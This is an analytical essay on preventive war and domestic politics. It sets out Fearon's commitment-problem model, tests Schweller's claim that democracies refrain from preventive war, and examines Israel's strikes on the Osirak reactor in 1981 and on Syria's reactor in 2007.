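# Domestic politics and the decision to launch a preventive war

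## What is a preventive war, and what does the standard theory leave out?

A preventive war is a war that a state starts because it expects a rival to be stronger later. No enemy attack is imminent, but the state prefers to fight while the odds still favour it. The standard theory in political science treats each country as a single rational actor that compares fighting now with being in a weaker position later. In practice, presidents, cabinets, generals and party leaders make the decision. They have careers and rivals of their own, and they rarely bear the burdens of war as soldiers and taxpayers do. The main recent test is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. A government that expects a rival to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) may one day consider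 a similar attack.

### Preventive and pre-emptive

Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), defines preventive war narrowly, as a military response to an adverse shift in relative military power. The logic is "better now than later", and the issue in dispute is secondary to the shift in power. Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a good example. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, and Japanese leaders feared what Russia could do in East Asia once it had finished.

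A state starts a pre-emptive war, by contrast, because it believes an enemy attack is imminent. The textbook case is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967, when Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai. A state that pre-empts does not want a war but expects one and wants the advantage of striking first, whereas a state that starts a preventive war wants to fight soon to avoid the risk of a worse war later. Pre-emptive wars are also rare. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, is persuaded that they hardly ever happen, and his examples are 1967 and the First World War.

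A preventive strike is a limited attack with the preventive motive, usually on a weapons programme. Israel's bombing of the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak in 1981 is the standard example. Whether such a strike makes sense depends on how much it destroys, how fast the target can rebuild and how the target responds. Planners have to consider in advance the risk that the target will hit back hard and turn the strike into the war they hoped to avoid.

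Governments that start preventive wars tend to call them pre-emptive, because most people accept pre-emption as self-defence, while prevention has a bad name. President Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States", which the Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (2004) quotes to show how strongly American leaders rejected the idea in the early Cold War. Half a century later, George W. Bush's administration presented its case for invading Iraq as pre-emption, though nobody claimed to see Iraqi forces preparing to attack. Even *Preemption in Iraq*, a report by the Washington defence think tank CSBA that supported the invasion, called it preventive and put the administration's word in quotation marks. Colin Gray, in a monograph for the US Army's Strategic Studies Institute, held that the whole argument of those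 years had been about prevention.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report commissioned by the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's long-range planning office, described the distinction between preemptive and preventive war as largely a moral preference. It also said that the academics who accused Bush of blurring the terms had trouble drawing the line themselves. This criticism is partly right, since "imminent" is a matter of degree, but the two motives predict different behaviour. An enemy troop withdrawal would reassure a state that fears an attack next week, but not one that fears its rival's growth over ten years.

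### The commitment problem

A state that expects to decline needs some further reason to fight. War destroys things, so for any outcome a war might produce, there is some settlement that would leave both sides better off. The rising state also has good reason to offer one, since it does not want to be attacked while it is still weak. James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argued that older accounts of preventive war had not explained why the two sides fail to reach such a settlement. His answer was that the rising state cannot bind itself today not to use its greater power tomorrow, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

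Suppose a disputed province yields 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.7, and the winner would keep the province for both periods. In the second period, the declining state's probability of winning drops to 0.2. Fighting a war in either period reduces its payoff by 0.2.

- Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.2.
- Peace is worth at most 1 now and 0 later, so 1.

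The declining state gets 0 in the second period because the balance of power by then lets the rising state set the terms. The rising state has to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 1 − 0.2 = 0. Even if the rising state hands over the entire province in the first period, the declining state gets less than 1.2 from peace, so it attacks.

War leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. Suppose the rising state also loses 0.2 by fighting, so that it can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.2 = 0.4 from a war now. A deal that gave the declining state 0.7 of the yield in each period would leave it with 1.4 and its rival with 0.6, which is more than either can expect from war. The rising state would accept this deal, but the declining state knows that its rival could break it in the second period and take everything.

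Small changes in these numbers would be enough to keep the peace. The declining state could do better by waiting if its later chance of winning were above 0.4 or if the war cost it more than 0.4. It would also not attack if it could somehow bargain well enough to capture the whole saving from avoiding a second-period war, because it would then get 0.4 in that period and 1.4 overall.

Fearon's general version runs over endless periods. Call the rising state's chance of victory p₁ before the shift in power and p₂ after it. Let c be the declining state's cost of war, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that both states give to the next period relative to the present one. The declining state attacks when

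δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

This condition makes war too easy to justify because it treats the cost of war as a one-time loss while the prize lasts forever. For very patient states, δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is close to zero, so nearly any decline would justify a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Robert Powell (2006) assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize and that the declining state makes all the offers, which gives it the better bargaining position. War still breaks out, but only if the shift in power is big enough. If war destroys a fifth of the prize and both states are very patient, the declining state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. Powell concludes more generally that large, rapid shifts in power are the dangerous ones.

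In this theory, neither state is malicious, and both agree about who is stronger and understand each other's motives. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be invaded. In 1914, for example, Austrian and German leaders feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. A Russian promise of restraint there would have been worthless, because Austria would have had to tolerate a more assertive policy once Russia was stronger. Fearon does not think this logic caused the war on its own, but it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.

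Declining states often do not attack. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China build nuclear weapons. Levy's survey lists conditions that push a state towards attack, and they correspond to the numbers in the example. A declining state is more tempted to attack when it expects the shift in power to be large, fast and permanent, when its rival seems likely to exploit its new strength, and when it expects to win now with few losses. It is less tempted when it can find allies, rearm or revive its economy instead. A rival crossing a threshold, such as building its first nuclear weapon, is especially dangerous because so much power shifts at once.

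### Treating a state as one person

The argument so far assumes that a state is a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with one set of interests. Fearon compared the states in his article to billiard balls, and in a footnote he called the domestic causes of war very important empirically before setting them aside. He argued that nobody can say how much domestic politics matters without first knowing what a unitary state would do. That seems right, and the two-period example, with its comparison of 1.2 and 1, is most useful as that baseline. But for a long time theorists went no further. In *Domestic Politics and War* (1988), Levy found that historians gave internal politics a large role in explaining particular wars, while none of the leading theories of war included it.

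The standard theory leaves out who bears the burden of a preventive war, who gains from it, who advises the leader, who can veto the war, and how long the leader expects to stay in power.

The 0.2 in the example is the country's cost, and a leader may bear very little of it. Later writers call the gap between a leader's share of the gains and share of the costs political bias. *Politically Motivated Opposition to War*, by Levy and Mabe, traces the suspicion that politicians profit from wars to Thucydides, who thought that Alcibiades backed the Athenian expedition to Sicily in 415 BC partly to advance his own career. Powell formalizes this idea. In one of his models, two factions compete for power inside a state, and the faction in office must share some of the country's wealth with the other. The terms on offer are good enough that the state would choose peace if it were a single actor. But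 if winning a war makes the ruling faction more likely to stay in office, it may fight anyway, because a larger share of the country's wealth can leave it better off even after the war reduces the total.

The standard theory also leaves out who supplies estimates such as the 0.7 and the 0.2. They usually come from the armed forces and the intelligence services, whose institutional interests may colour them. In 1914, for example, German military leaders judged that they could beat Russia alone for years to come but might lose a two-front war against Russia and France by 1917. A leader persuaded by the estimates may still need the consent of a cabinet, a legislature, a coalition partner or a party committee. Public opinion can also restrain a leader, though less firmly. The political scientist Scott Silverstone argues that Britain and France held back when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland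 in 1936 partly because they feared that a preventive war would look illegitimate at home. Levy thinks the argument is important but needs more evidence.

Whether a preventive war is worthwhile to a leader depends partly on how long they expect to stay in office. A leader who is certain to leave after the first period, and cares about nothing beyond it, values a war now at 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and peace at up to 1. That leader keeps the peace even though the country, as a unitary actor, would fight. Levy makes the same point about elected politicians, who suffer the political damage from a war today but can leave the harm from delay to their successors. He adds that psychologists have found people take bigger risks to avoid losses than to make gains, and a leader watching the country decline is facing losses. Fear of loss could therefore push a leader towards war even when a short time in office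 favours waiting, and theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger.

### How researchers code regimes, disputes and motives

Researchers who test these claims across many countries have to sort governments into types. In a democracy, voters can remove the leader in competitive elections. Studies of war usually measure democracy with a scale such as the Polity index, which rates each country from −10 to +10 each year, and count a country as democratic if it scores at or above a threshold of about 6 or 7. Autocracies also differ widely among themselves. In a personalist regime, one person controls appointments and policy, and no body can check or remove that person. In a party-based regime, the ruling party's elite can check and remove the leader. The standard source, *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014), catalogues 280 autocratic regimes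 and also separates out military governments and monarchies. It gives each regime a single label for its entire duration, so a regime can remain classified as party-based even after its ruler has gradually taken all power within the party.

Wars, usually defined as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths, are too rare for most statistical work, so researchers mostly study militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Jones, Bremer and Singer (1996) counted more than 2,000 of these disputes between 1816 and 1992, and the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* extends the record to 2014. Because the disputes range from verbal threats to combat, findings about them may not apply to wars. Gibler and Miller (2023) reported an overwhelming number of errors in the original records and published a corrected dataset. It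 also ends in 2014, so neither dataset covers the war with Iran.

None of these datasets has a reliable column for preventive motives, and it would be hard to add one. Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive or strategy rather than a preventive war, because almost every war has several causes and he can think of no case in which this motive was enough on its own. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, by contrast, judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. They can disagree about the same wars because they use different criteria for the label. Scholars even classify the war of 1914 as pre-emptive in one literature and preventive in another.

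Levy points out that counts of soldiers, factories and people are of limited use because they capture gradual growth but miss the sudden jumps that have most alarmed rivals, such as the trans-Siberian railway, the Czech arms sales to Egypt in 1955 and the Iraqi nuclear programme. Relying on data about who made the first military move can also lead researchers to the wrong side, because a government with a preventive motive may try to provoke its rival into starting the war, as German leaders did in 1914 when they insisted on letting Russia mobilise before them.

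Public statements are a poor guide to leaders' motives because, as the Iraq case illustrates, leaders choose the justification most likely to win support. They may disguise prevention as pre-emption, or play up a distant nuclear threat to build support for a war they want for other reasons. Private records are better evidence, but governments tend to keep them closed for decades. A researcher who looks only at wars will also miss the cases in which leaders felt the same fear, discussed an attack and decided to wait.

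## Do democracies refrain from preventive war?

Many scholars and politicians have believed that democracies cannot start preventive wars. Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War*, traces the idea back at least to the 1930s and quotes Cordell Hull, Franklin Roosevelt's secretary of state, who said that democracies "do not engage in preventive attacks except with great difficulty". Schweller (1992), in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War*, tested a stronger claim against history. He wrote that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever initiated one. If he is right, a declining democracy will keep the peace even when power calculations favour war, and rising states have little to fear from it.

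### Schweller's claim

In the cases Schweller studied, every great power that launched a preventive war, from Sparta against Athens to Nazi Germany against the Soviet Union, was undemocratic. He looked only at dominant powers losing their lead to a rising challenger, and he counted only conflicts above the usual threshold for a war. He left out colonial wars because he thinks that ruling an empire differs too much from dealing with other states. He also expects democratic opinion and institutions to prevent attacks on strong opponents but not on weak ones. He does not say that autocracies always attack. In 1866, for example, Napoleon III's France stood aside while Prussia defeated Austria and began to unite Germany.

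In his account, instead of starting a preventive war, a declining democracy accommodates a rising democracy, as Britain did with the United States. Against a rising autocracy, it forms defensive alliances or builds up its own strength, which is called internal balancing. The United States did both against the Soviet Union after 1945.

Israel's record is hard to reconcile with the statement that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. In his notes, Schweller cites studies of the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Osirak raid of 1981 and the preventive aspects of the 1982 invasion of Lebanon. These cases do not contradict his claim about great powers, because Israel is not one. He also notes that Israel armed itself heavily, with military spending taking about half of the national budget between 1966 and 1975, which may well make it an unusual democracy. But if enough danger can make a democracy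 behave like an autocracy, danger explains part of the pattern of democratic restraint, and only states that feel endangered think about preventive war in the first place.

### Why voters might object

Schweller's explanation relies on public opinion and on the institutions that make leaders respect it. It has four premises:

1. Voters pay for wars in money and lives. They are especially unwilling to pay for a war that nobody has provoked and whose benefit is a guess about the future.
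2. Citizens of liberal societies think it immoral to kill people over what their government might do one day.
3. Leaders respect these views because they can lose elections, and because a legislature may be able to stop them. A leader who fights can never prove that the war prevented something worse.
4. Preventive war needs secrecy and speed, while democracies deliberate slowly and in public.

Silverstone objects that voters' dislike of losing lives and money applies to every war, so it cannot explain a special aversion to preventive ones. This is a little unfair, since Schweller's point is that voters will not accept the same losses without a provocation. A bigger problem for Schweller's argument is that the amount of restraint depends on the losses expected. In August 1954, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether the United States should go to war with Russia while it still had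 the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs. 76% disagreed and 13% agreed. But such a war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and brought at least a counterattack on Europe, and Silverstone notes that many dictators would have refused it as well. A war with small expected losses is a better test of whether voters object to prevention itself.

The evidence that moral objections keep democracies from launching preventive wars is mixed. NSC-68, the American strategy paper of 1950, described a surprise attack on the Soviet Union as repugnant to many Americans and said that responsibility for one would be "morally corrosive", but it predicted that the public would probably rally behind the war. President Truman rejected preventive war on principle, but President Eisenhower raised the idea with his advisers more than once and dropped it for practical reasons, including Soviet retaliation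 and the question of what to do with the world after winning.

Silverstone later measured support for the norm in a national survey in November 2003, with support from the Carnegie Council. 76% of respondents agreed that the United States should not attack states that pose no imminent threat. Support for the principle fell sharply when the question described a particular threat. If another country was developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 50% supported using force and 43% opposed it. When the question named Iran as the country suspected of building nuclear weapons, 47% supported force and 43% opposed it. Republicans and conservatives supported force by large margins, and Democrats and liberals opposed it by equally large ones.

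Gallup asked about one terrible war, while Silverstone asked about a principle and then about smaller wars, so the surveys cannot show that the American norm against preventive war had collapsed since Truman's day. A simpler reading is that the norm was always conditional. Levy quotes the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that the American public supports really bold action only in response to "great anger or great fright". The attacks of 11 September 2001 produced both, and it looked as though the United States could beat Iraq without intolerable losses.

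### Sinai, 1956

The American diplomat George Kennan thought that preventive war required secret deliberation and quick decisions, and that the American separation of powers made both impossible. Eisenhower likewise worried about assembling Congress in secret to vote on a surprise attack. Parliamentary governments find this less difficult, as Israel showed in 1956.

In *Democracy and Preventive War*, Levy and Gochal (2001) studied how Israel responded when Egypt arranged to buy a large quantity of arms from Czechoslovakia in 1955. Fighting early became more attractive because Israeli leaders already believed that a "second round" of the 1948 war was inevitable and had failed to secure arms from France or the United States to offset Egypt's. Israel later agreed on a plan in secret with France and Britain. According to Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, Israel attacked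 Egyptian forces in Sinai on 29 October 1956, the British and French air forces joined two days later, and their troops landed at the Suez Canal on 5 November. The Israeli cabinet debated and authorised the war, as Lahav (2010) describes in *A Small Nation Goes to War*, so the government followed a democratic procedure, but it did not hold a public debate.

Sinai is one of Levy's examples of a war with more than one cause. Fear of Egypt's new weapons may have been necessary for it, but other things were necessary too. British and French participation was probably one, and both governments had their own quarrel with Egypt over the canal. Domestic politics may have been another. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) gives internal causes as much weight as external ones. In its account, mass immigration between 1948 and 1951 caused a severe economic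 crisis, which brought together a war coalition of David Ben-Gurion (both prime minister and defence minister), the bosses of his Mapai party, and the army. Each had different interests and saw war as a way to advance them.

If that account is even partly right, democratic politics supplied some of the reasons for the war. The Sinai war also fits poorly with the idea that democracies attack only the weak. Egypt was much larger than Israel, and Israeli leaders feared it because it was about to become better armed. However, Israel did not have to fight Egypt alone.

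### Iraq in 2003 as a coding problem

To count the invasion of Iraq as a preventive war, a researcher has to show that American leaders expected Iraq to grow stronger, that they did not expect an attack soon, and that fear of a stronger Iraq moved them to act. The second condition is the easiest to show. In October 2002 the director of the CIA, George Tenet, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Iraq appeared to be refraining from terrorist attacks on the United States. The agency thought Iraq was most likely to use its worst weapons if the United States attacked first. The debate in Washington over the war had also lasted nearly 18 months before American forces were ready, which suggests that leaders did not see an emergency.

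The expected shift in power is harder to establish. Iraq could never have overtaken the United States, but officials argued that an Iraqi nuclear weapon would make any future war in the Gulf far more costly and might embolden Saddam Hussein to test American resolve. Levy's definition covers limited shifts of this kind. Yet supporters of the war admitted they did not know how soon the shift would come. Senator John Warner, who co-sponsored the resolution authorising force, said Iraq might be six months or six years from a finished weapon, and argued for acting at once because waiting was the riskiest option. Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, said the United States could not wait for proof that Iraq was building one. These officials were acting on the possibility of decline, while the standard theory describes a state that expects it.

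Motive is the most disputed part. In the congressional debate of October 2002, 95% of senators and 84% of voting representatives explained their positions. Silverstone read the full transcripts and counted how often they gave each of eleven reasons. Among supporters, 71% in the House and 68% in the Senate linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. Much of this fear concerned what terrorists might do with Iraqi weapons, and only part concerned Iraq's own growing strength. Levy's narrow definition of preventive war would exclude some of it, while a definition that covers any war against a grave future threat would include it all. Some supporters made a preventive argument by comparing Iraq to Germany in the 1930s. Others said that the war would simply continue the one of 1991, which is not a preventive reason.

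According to Levy's presidential address to the International Studies Association, *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), American leaders used popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as a main rationale for war in 1991 and especially in 2003. That public rationale does not reveal what George W. Bush and his advisers wanted privately.

The administration's private motive matters less to Schweller's theory than its public case, though, because the theory predicts that voters and legislators will reject the argument for preventive war when they hear it. In October 2002 they heard it at length, and the House passed the resolution by 296 votes to 133 and the Senate with 77% in favour. If the administration had other aims and argued for prevention because it expected that argument to persuade people, the vote is even stronger evidence against the theory.

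Of the opponents who spoke in the House debate, 70% rejected preventive war as wrong in principle, and only 31% pointed to the practical drawbacks of fighting without an imminent threat. But they made up 23% of everyone who spoke, and nearly all of them were liberals. The Republican majority leader, Dick Armey, said that an unprovoked attack would not be consistent with what America had been as a nation, but he then voted for the resolution. Elections and legislatures make leaders answer to public opinion, so they restrain a leader only when enough of the public objects.

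### Britain and France in the 1930s

Democratic restraint seems to have done the most harm during Germany's rise in the 1930s. Adolf Hitler sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, and Britain and France did nothing to remove them. Ripsman and Levy, in *The Preventive War that Never Happened* (2007), describe this passivity as one of the leading anomalies for the theory of preventive war. As Schweller would predict, the two democracies let a hostile power rearm.

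Evidence suggests that public opinion mattered. Stanley Baldwin, Britain's prime minister at the time of the Rhineland crisis, later told the House of Commons that nothing would have made losing the election more certain than calling for rearmament. Anthony Eden, his foreign secretary, recalled that "literally nobody" in Britain was prepared to use force against Hitler's first breach of an international agreement. Silverstone's argument about legitimacy at home is consistent with this evidence.

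But British leaders had another reason to wait. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect appeasement to prevent a war for good. They believed that Germany had gained the military advantage by 1936 and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. In the two-period example, Britain expected its chance of winning to rise, which gave it a reason to delay and Germany a reason to hurry. An autocrat in Baldwin's position could have chosen to wait for the same reason.

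Historians disagree about whether the British estimate was right. Stephen Schuker argues that Germany was already far stronger than Britain and France combined by the time of the crisis, and that the last chances to stop it came in the first half of the decade. Williamson Murray thinks the Allies could have beaten Germany as late as 1938. But explaining the decision requires knowing what leaders believed at the time, and there is strong evidence that they believed they were weak.

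Democracy may still have played a part earlier. If Baldwin was right about the voters, they helped to keep Britain poorly armed, which then made an attack unattractive. The years from 1933 to 1935 would be a better test, because Germany was weaker and the Allies still held back. Even then, a government could have had good reasons to refrain. In *Preventive War and the Political Costs of War Initiation* (2008), Silverstone argues that an Allied attack in the mid-1930s would have looked like unprovoked aggression to Germans and strengthened their support for a war of revenge. He concludes that attacking would not have spared the Allies the terrible losses of the later war. Because this argument is about German politics, it would apply whether or not the attacker was a democracy.

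### Attacks on nuclear programmes

There have been too few wars to settle the question, but attacks on nuclear programmes provide some further evidence. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every attack on a nuclear facility from 1941 to 2000, along with every known case in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. They then tested statistically which conditions made attacks and serious plans more likely.

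The clearest result is that states were far more likely to attack a nuclear programme if they had a history of violent conflict with its owner. Fox and colleagues obtained the same estimate when they reran the analysis in 2020. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012) applied this result to Iran and judged an attack less likely than the press implied, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with Iran, though both have since done so.

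States were also much more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian country's nuclear programme than a democracy's. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, adds that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, although the democracies Australia, Britain, France and India all considered or built a bomb. He suggests that governments expect autocrats to be less predictable and more willing to use nuclear threats. Alliances probably explain some of the difference too. He points out that nobody could imagine the United States bombing British reactors in the early 1950s.

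His summary does not list the attacker's own regime among the main causes, but his list of cases counts against the idea that democracies refrain from such attacks. Britain and the United States attacked German facilities in the Second World War. Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s. The United States struck Iraqi sites in 1991, 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998. By Fuhrmann and Kreps's count, only two attacks up to 2012 took place in peacetime, and Israel carried out both, in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Autocracies appear more often among the governments that planned attacks but never carried them out. Egypt considered striking Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1967, for instance, and the Soviet Union considered attacks on China and South Africa.

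This list suggests that Schweller's restraints have little effect on small operations. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. A government can prepare a raid like that in secret, and it barely affects voters unless the target retaliates. The list does not prove that democracies are more aggressive, because most of the countries they attacked were hostile autocracies, and few autocracies had air forces able to do the same.

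### Which version of the claim survives?

Most of the disputed cases turn on what counts as a preventive war or on whether democracy was the reason for restraint.

| Case | What happened | Why it is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1945–54 | The United States did not attack | It had too few bombs at first and feared retaliation later |
| Britain and France, 1936 | They let Germany remilitarise the Rhineland | British leaders thought they would be stronger later |
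| Sinai, 1956 | Israel attacked Egypt after the Czech arms deal | Other causes were also necessary, and Israel had powerful partners |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor | This was a single raid, far too small to count as a war |
| Lebanon, 1982 | Israel invaded | Prevention was only one aspect of the war |
| Iraq, 2003 | The United States invaded with the approval of Congress | Iraq was weak, and supporters had several motives |

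Democracies have started preventive wars, on any definition broad enough to include Sinai or Iraq. In his 2008 address, Levy called the claim that they never do so too strong. He later described a weaker version, that democracies are more constrained than other states, as plausible and worth testing.

Testing the weaker version requires comparing how often democracies and autocracies attacked when they faced a similar decline, not just counting wars. But democratic great powers have faced few such declines. Suppose they had faced five and never attacked. If their true chance of attacking was one in four each time, there would still be about a 24% chance of that record (0.75^5). So even a perfect record over a handful of cases would be weak evidence about the next one.

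The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that democracies rarely start preventive wars against opponents who can hurt them badly. No democratic great power has done anything like what Japan did in 1941, when it attacked the much stronger United States because it expected its own position to get worse. That supports Schweller's argument. But the Soviet Union also held back from striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, and there are good military explanations for American restraint in the 1950s and British restraint in 1936. Democracy probably adds some restraint beyond the ordinary fear of losing, though the evidence cannot show how much. The restraint is much less reliable against weak opponents, as the attacks on Iraq in 2003 and Iran in 2026 show.

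## Why has Israel attacked its neighbours' nuclear programmes?

Israel has bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, and between 2010 and 2012 its leaders came close to attacking Iran but held back. Israelis call their policy of not letting an enemy state acquire nuclear weapons the Begin Doctrine, after Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the first raid in 1981. Critics have often suspected Israeli prime ministers of attacking partly to keep their jobs. The suspicion is reasonable because a few defectors can bring down their coalitions. Testing it requires looking at when each prime minister made his decision, who objected and what the prime minister stood to gain.

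### Osirak, 1981

Israel spent years trying to stop Iraq's Osirak reactor without bombing it. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) lists about a dozen approaches to France, which was supplying the reactor, and others to Italy, West Germany and the United States. In April 1979 saboteurs damaged the reactor core at a factory near Toulon, and in June 1980 an unknown attacker in Paris killed the head of Iraq's nuclear programme. Time's *Attack*, published soon after Israel bombed the reactor, reported that the French suspected the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, of both.

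Military planning began well before any election campaign. Israeli officers started a target file on the reactor in the winter of 1979, and in June 1980 Begin approved a secret aerial survey of it. In a cable sent two days after the raid, the US embassy in Tel Aviv recalled warning Washington the previous year that Israel might act against the reactor within six months, possibly by bombing it (National Security Archive, 1981).

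Begin's ministers argued about the raid in the autumn of 1980. According to Time, the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the interior and education ministers opposed it because they feared it would damage relations with the United States. Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, and Yitzhak Shamir, the foreign minister, supported it. Among Israel's security chiefs, Yitzhak Hofi, the director of the Mossad, and Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, had serious doubts, while the army's chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, was in favour. Begin was also acting as defence minister because Ezer Weizman had resigned, and Ford thinks the cabinet heard less dissent as a result. In late October, after a report that Iraq had received weapons-grade uranium, the cabinet approved the attack in principle by ten votes to six.

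Just over seven months later, on 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor. The election was on 30 June, and the opposition Labor Party accused Begin of timing the raid to win votes. In May he had still been behind Labor's leader, Shimon Peres, in the polls. Inflation had reached 133% in 1980, and the finance minister had resigned in January 1981. According to the National Library of Israel, Begin then brought the election forward from November to June. Ford concludes that Israel chose the timing of the raid mainly because of domestic political pressures.

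The order of events makes it hard to extend that conclusion to the decision to attack. When the cabinet voted in October 1980, the election was not due for more than a year. Begin cancelled the first of five planned dates for the raid, in November 1980, because of the fighting between Iran and Iraq. A later date, 10 May 1981, was seven weeks before the election. Begin postponed the raid again after Peres, his opponent, sent him a secret letter pointing out that France would be electing a president that day, and this delay is partly why the raid came so close to the Israeli election.

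Begin could still have waited a few more weeks. Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff who spoke for Labor on the issue, argued that the reactor was further from completion than Begin claimed. JTA's *Israel raid becomes tangled in election campaign politics*, a news agency report from that week, also gives his argument that Begin could have ordered the raid in July, because he would have stayed in office for months even if he lost the election. The government answered that nobody could bomb the reactor once it was running, because the fallout might reach Baghdad, and that it could start up in early July or early September. A July start would have left almost no time for a raid after the vote, while a September start would have left two months.

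Even if Begin did not expect the raid to win him votes, the election may also have hastened it, because he had reason to think that Peres would become prime minister and would not bomb the reactor. The Jerusalem Post's *First word when Armageddon loomed*, an account by an aide who was with Begin that day, quotes the letter in which Peres urged him "to desist from this thing". Peres also called the Israeli estimates of Iraq's progress unrealistic and warned that the raid could help bring about the disaster it was meant to prevent. He later insisted that he had objected only to the date, but these arguments are against the raid itself. A leader who cares what happens after he leaves office and distrusts his likely successor has a reason to act while he can.

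Begin's behaviour after the raid is better evidence of an electoral motive. Israel had decided not to claim responsibility, but Begin did so anyway, "apparently due to the upcoming elections", Amos Yadlin writes in *The Begin Doctrine*, published by INSS, a research institute in Tel Aviv. Yadlin flew one of the eight bombers and later headed military intelligence. Begin also held a press conference and gave a Knesset committee the text of a private letter from Peres. Time wrote that his justifications would have been more convincing without the "persistent odor of electioneering". Begin's party, Likud, won the election by a single seat, so even a small gain from the raid could have decided it. But Begin could not have counted on a gain beforehand, because he would probably have lost if Iraq had shot down and captured several pilots.

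Fear of Iraq is enough to explain why Israel wanted the reactor gone. After the raid, the Israeli government said in a statement, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), that the reactor was meant to produce bombs and that Israel would be their target. Israeli intelligence believed Iraq might have a bomb within a year, but few outsiders thought the danger was close, and nuclear regulators thought it would take ten years. The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel's raid* reported that inspectors and French technicians would almost certainly have detected any military use of the reactor before Iraq could finish a weapon. Israelis replied that detecting it did not guarantee that anyone would stop it. This was a commitment problem, because neither Iraq's promises nor France's could bind Iraq later.

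A theory based on threat can also explain why Israel's attack on Iraq's nuclear programme was so limited. Lobell argues in *Why Israel launched a preventive military strike on Iraq's nuclear weapons program* that the programme was hard to convert into other kinds of power. Israeli leaders could therefore treat it separately from the rest of Iraq's strength, first delay it by other means, and then destroy it without fighting a wider war.

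Peres's warning was at least partly right. Ford estimates that the raid gave Israel five to ten years, but finds that Saddam Hussein still wanted a nuclear weapon and changed his methods.

### Syria, 2007

When Israel found a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, Ehud Olmert was in a worse political position than Begin had been. His war against Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia, in the summer of 2006 had gone badly. In April 2007 an official commission accused him of serious failures in deciding to fight it, and one poll that spring put his approval at about 3%. His foreign minister, Tzipi Livni, called on him to resign.

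Olmert first asked George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bass (2015), in *A Surprise Out of Zion?*, finds that the American vice president, Dick Cheney, favoured a strike, while the national security adviser, the defense secretary and the secretary of state opposed it. Bush declined. According to Mosaic's *The Lessons of Israel's Destruction of the Syrian Nuclear Reactor* (2019), he also told Olmert that he expected Israel to show restraint. Olmert ordered the raid anyway, and Bush did not reprimand him. Begin had consulted nobody in Washington before the 1981 attack, and the Reagan administration responded by withholding four F-16 aircraft and supporting a critical resolution at the United Nations. Bass attributes the milder reaction in 2007 to the months of consultation before the raid.

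Few Israeli officials thought the country could tolerate Syria's reactor, but officials disagreed about when and how to destroy it. Ehud Barak, who became defence minister in June 2007, wanted more time to prepare, and later said the first plans were not good enough. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert's allies suspected that Barak was hoping Olmert would lose office, which would have let someone else decide. If they were right, political ambition gave Barak a reason to delay. The security cabinet approved the attack on 5 September with one abstention, and the air force destroyed the reactor that night.

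Olmert then said nothing in public. Syria bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons, and Israeli planners worried much more about the war that might follow than about the raid itself. They reasoned that President Bashar al-Assad could avoid retaliating if nobody forced him to admit what he had lost. Yadlin, then head of military intelligence, calls this giving Assad "room for denial", and Assad did not retaliate. Israel officially confirmed the raid only in March 2018, nine years after Olmert left office.

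Of Israel's attacks on its neighbours' nuclear programmes, the 2007 strike on Syria is the hardest to explain by the leader's need for votes. Israeli voters knew something about it, because foreign newspapers reported an Israeli air raid within days. But a prime minister looking for a rise in the polls would have wanted to claim the attack publicly, as Begin did, and Olmert chose a plan that depended on staying silent. If Syria had fired missiles at Israeli cities, he would also have led the country into a second damaging war in just over a year.

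### Iran, 2010 to 2012

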